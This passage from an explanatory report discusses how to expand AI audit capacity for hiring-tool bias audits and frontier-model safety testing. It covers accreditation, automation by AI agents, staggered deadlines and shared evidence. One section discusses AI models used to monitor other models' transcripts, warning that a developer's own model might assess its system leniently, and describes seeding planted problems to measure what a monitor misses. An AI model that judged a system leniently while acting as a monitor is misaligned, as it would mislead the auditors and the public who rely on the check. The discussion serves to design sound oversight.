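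Sullivan has more to gain from such rules. A-LIGN's *Patrick Sullivan* page advertises SOC 2 and ISO 42001 audits among the firm's services, and strict entry rules would protect an established firm from cheaper rivals. The argument may still be right. New York City sets no minimum standard for audit work, and one audit published there used applicant scores from a random-number generator.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a shortage can also lower quality, because demanding more audits than competent auditors can supply encourages them to cut corners. On this view, lawmakers should increase demand only as fast as the supply of good auditors grows. The paper therefore recommends that companies, donors and insurers pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how good the audits are. Such reports would also fill many of the gaps in today's headcounts.

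Another reply is to let new auditors in but inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body, modelled on the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created for financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. To check an audit, it could give a second auditor the same access as the first and see whether both reached the same conclusion.

Repeating audits of hiring software would take fairly little work. At four weeks each, repeating 5% of the 330 audits in the earlier high estimate would require about 66 weeks, or one and a half full-time auditors for a year. But repeating just one of the longest frontier audits in that estimate would occupy eight people for nine months, and they would have to come from the same small group of experts. The inspection body would also have to pay more than ordinary government salaries to attract them, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

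A third approach would change who chooses and pays the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation and funding and protect evaluators' independence. It criticizes the fact that AI companies now either test their own systems or select the outside testers. A body that chose the auditor would have no reason to prefer a lenient one, so price would matter less. But the body would take time to create and could become a bottleneck, like Europe's approval of medical-device assessors.

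### What software and AI agents can take over

Automation can increase the number of audits without adding auditors. Software can already do the simplest part of bias auditing. Eticas, a bias-audit firm, has a program for New York City's audits, and any such program can calculate every impact ratio in seconds once it has the right data. Frontier-safety testers can use AI agents for more varied work, such as writing test code and reading the resulting transcripts.

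| Task | What software or AI agents can do | What people still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratios | Calculate them all | Choose the data and decide what "selected" means |
| Missing applicant data | Calculate the range of possible results | Persuade employers and vendors to supply the data |
| Hacking test | Write much of the code | Choose the threat and check that the test represents it |
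| Transcripts | Flag refusals, broken tools and shortcuts | Check the flags and read a sample of the rest |
| Review of controls | Sort documents and compare logs with policies | Interview staff and take responsibility for the opinion |

The entries are judgements based on the work each kind of audit involves. They suggest that software will save bias auditors little time. If an audit takes 20 working days and the calculations take two of them, software that did all the calculations would save at most 10% of the auditor's time. Auditors spend most of the rest choosing data and dealing with clients and vendors.

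Cheap software could even make undercutting easier, because someone with no understanding of discrimination could use it to produce a professional-looking report. The tools may also be faulty. According to a World Privacy Forum report cited by the UK government, up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

OpenAI's figures for its own researchers give some idea of how much agents could help safety testers. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time, and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users, where they succeeded 25% of the time.

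A success rate of 46% does not save 46% of the work, because someone has to check the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours, checking an agent's attempt takes *c* hours and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expected time with the agent is:

time per task = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

Suppose the task takes three hours and the check takes 45 minutes. At a success rate of 46%, the average time falls to about 2 hours 22 minutes, a saving of 21%. At 79% the saving is 54%. At 25% there is no saving, because checking takes as much time as the successes save. At March's rate of 23%, the agent would have made the work slightly slower. This assumes that the checker notices every failure and that failed attempts are useless, and real agents may do better or worse on both counts.

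Reading transcripts seems more like monitoring a training run than writing code to serve models, so agents may be relatively good at it. If a test produces 1,000 transcripts and a person needs half an hour for each, reading them all would take 500 hours. If an agent flags 100 as suspicious, a tester could read those and a random 50 of the other 900 in 75 hours. If the tester found no problems in those 50, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 6% of the unflagged transcripts had a problem, which could still be about 50 transcripts.

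Agents also cost money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $528,000 over 220 working days. That is more than the top of METR's ordinary salary range. A testing organisation that used AI as heavily would either roughly double the cost of each tester or depend even more on computing power that AI companies give it.

Automation also makes some skills scarcer. METR reported in November 2026 that models' abilities were getting harder to measure, and models can't yet design useful tests. As models improve, they pass the existing tests, so testers need longer, harder tasks to find the models' limits. If three specialists must each attempt a 40-hour task to establish its difficulty, that task takes 120 hours of expert time before a model tries it. Agents can free engineers from routine coding while increasing the demand for people who can invent such tasks and judge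 answers that no program can grade.

Bias auditing has a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with value shifting from people who can calculate an impact ratio to people who can explain to a court why the data were suitable. In both fields, automation may also remove the routine tasks on which beginners learn. Since firms train many auditors on the job, automating those tasks now could mean fewer experienced auditors in five years.

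The best tool for reading an advanced model's transcripts may be another advanced model, but the companies being audited own the most capable ones. If an auditor uses a developer's own model to examine that developer, the model may share the tested system's blind spots or assess the system leniently, and the developer might learn from the auditor's queries what the audit is looking for. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive for auditors to see directly, which would raise the same concerns.

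Auditors can reduce this dependence by using a rival company's model, although the rival might benefit from a bad report, or by running an openly available model on their own computers, although that model may be less capable. They can also add transcripts containing planted problems to the set and count how many the model catches. If it catches 18 out of 20, the auditors know roughly how much it misses, at least for problems like the ones they planted.

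Some accounting firms are going further. *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a firm whose external quality assessments are done by a team made up mainly of AI agents. An audit firm could copy this model, but a law such as Illinois's still requires a named lead auditor to sign the report. If agents let one person sign 40 reports a year instead of four, the signer's judgement becomes the scarce resource, and readers would want to know how much of each report the signer had checked.

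Cryptography might eventually replace part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. Researchers are working on proofs of fairness and privacy, so bias audits could benefit as well as frontier audits. The methods still need too much computing power to use at scale. A proof could show that a tool's impact ratio was above 0.80 on a particular dataset, but an auditor would still have to decide whether that dataset represented the real applicants.

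In the UK, public money for new tools has favoured advanced AI. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025, gave more than £500,000 to four teams developing ways to audit AI for bias. The government then announced an £11 million fund for assurance methods that address the risks of highly capable AI. Some of the resulting tools may also help bias auditors, especially tools for testing language models.

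### Staggered deadlines and shared evidence

Changing when audits take place could relieve a shortage without new auditors or tools. The table applies the hypothetical workloads from earlier to 12 frontier developers that each need one audit a year.

| Type of audit | Auditors needed if all 12 start together | Auditors needed if they start a month apart |
|---|---|---|
| Four people for three months | 48 | 12 |
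| Eight people for nine months | 96 | 72 |

Staggering the short audits reduces the number of auditors needed by three-quarters, because one team can do four audits in turn. The long audits overlap whatever the timetable, so staggering them reduces the number by only a quarter. Staggering therefore helps most with the short, limited audits that companies are likely to buy first.

The six companies in the White House Accord instead share a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors, and Stan reports that their dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January. They could still agree on different starting dates with their auditors. Illinois's law also sets a common starting date, so legislators might have to amend it to give each company its own month. More laws could make the rush worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*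 (2026) describes proposals from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and the industry, and nothing obliges these groups to coordinate their dates.

Bias auditing needs less help of this kind because in New York City, each employer's yearly renewal depends on the date of its last audit. A new state law with a single starting date could still create a rush, but legislators could avoid it by letting small employers start a year after large ones.

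Staggering audits would leave the last company in the queue without one for longer. If 12 companies started a month apart, the last would start 11 months after the first and might release several dangerous models in that time. Regulators could put the developers of the most capable models first. They could also separate the parts of an audit that change slowly from those that change quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of matters such as governance, with further checks after a major release or a serious incident. Accountants could do the periodic reviews in quiet months, leaving testers free when a new model arrived.

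Auditors could also save time by sharing evidence. A SOC 2 report may show who can change a company's software, whether its access logs are reliable and how it protects confidential data. A frontier auditor could use this to judge who might copy a model's weights. A bias auditor could use a similar report on a software vendor to judge whether anyone might have altered the hiring records. If an auditor can replace four weeks of security work with one week of checking an existing report, a ten-week review takes seven weeks.

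The two kinds of audit usually examine different companies, which limits how much evidence they can share. The overlap is greatest when a hiring-software vendor builds its product on a frontier developer's model. The vendor's auditor could then rely on the developer's security report and focus on how the product treats applicants. Neither that report nor a dangerous-capability evaluation would show whether the product is biased.

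The rules for such evidence are still changing. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) describes a draft revision that is open for comment until 15 January 2027, about two weeks before the Accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due. If the two use the same definitions, a company could collect evidence once for both; otherwise, auditors will have to check similar controls twice.

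Shared evidence can also spread mistakes. If a company left the computers it uses to train its models out of a SOC 2 examination, every later auditor who relied on the report without reading its scope would miss them too. Auditors who reuse a report should check what it covered, repeat a few of its tests and find out what has changed since.
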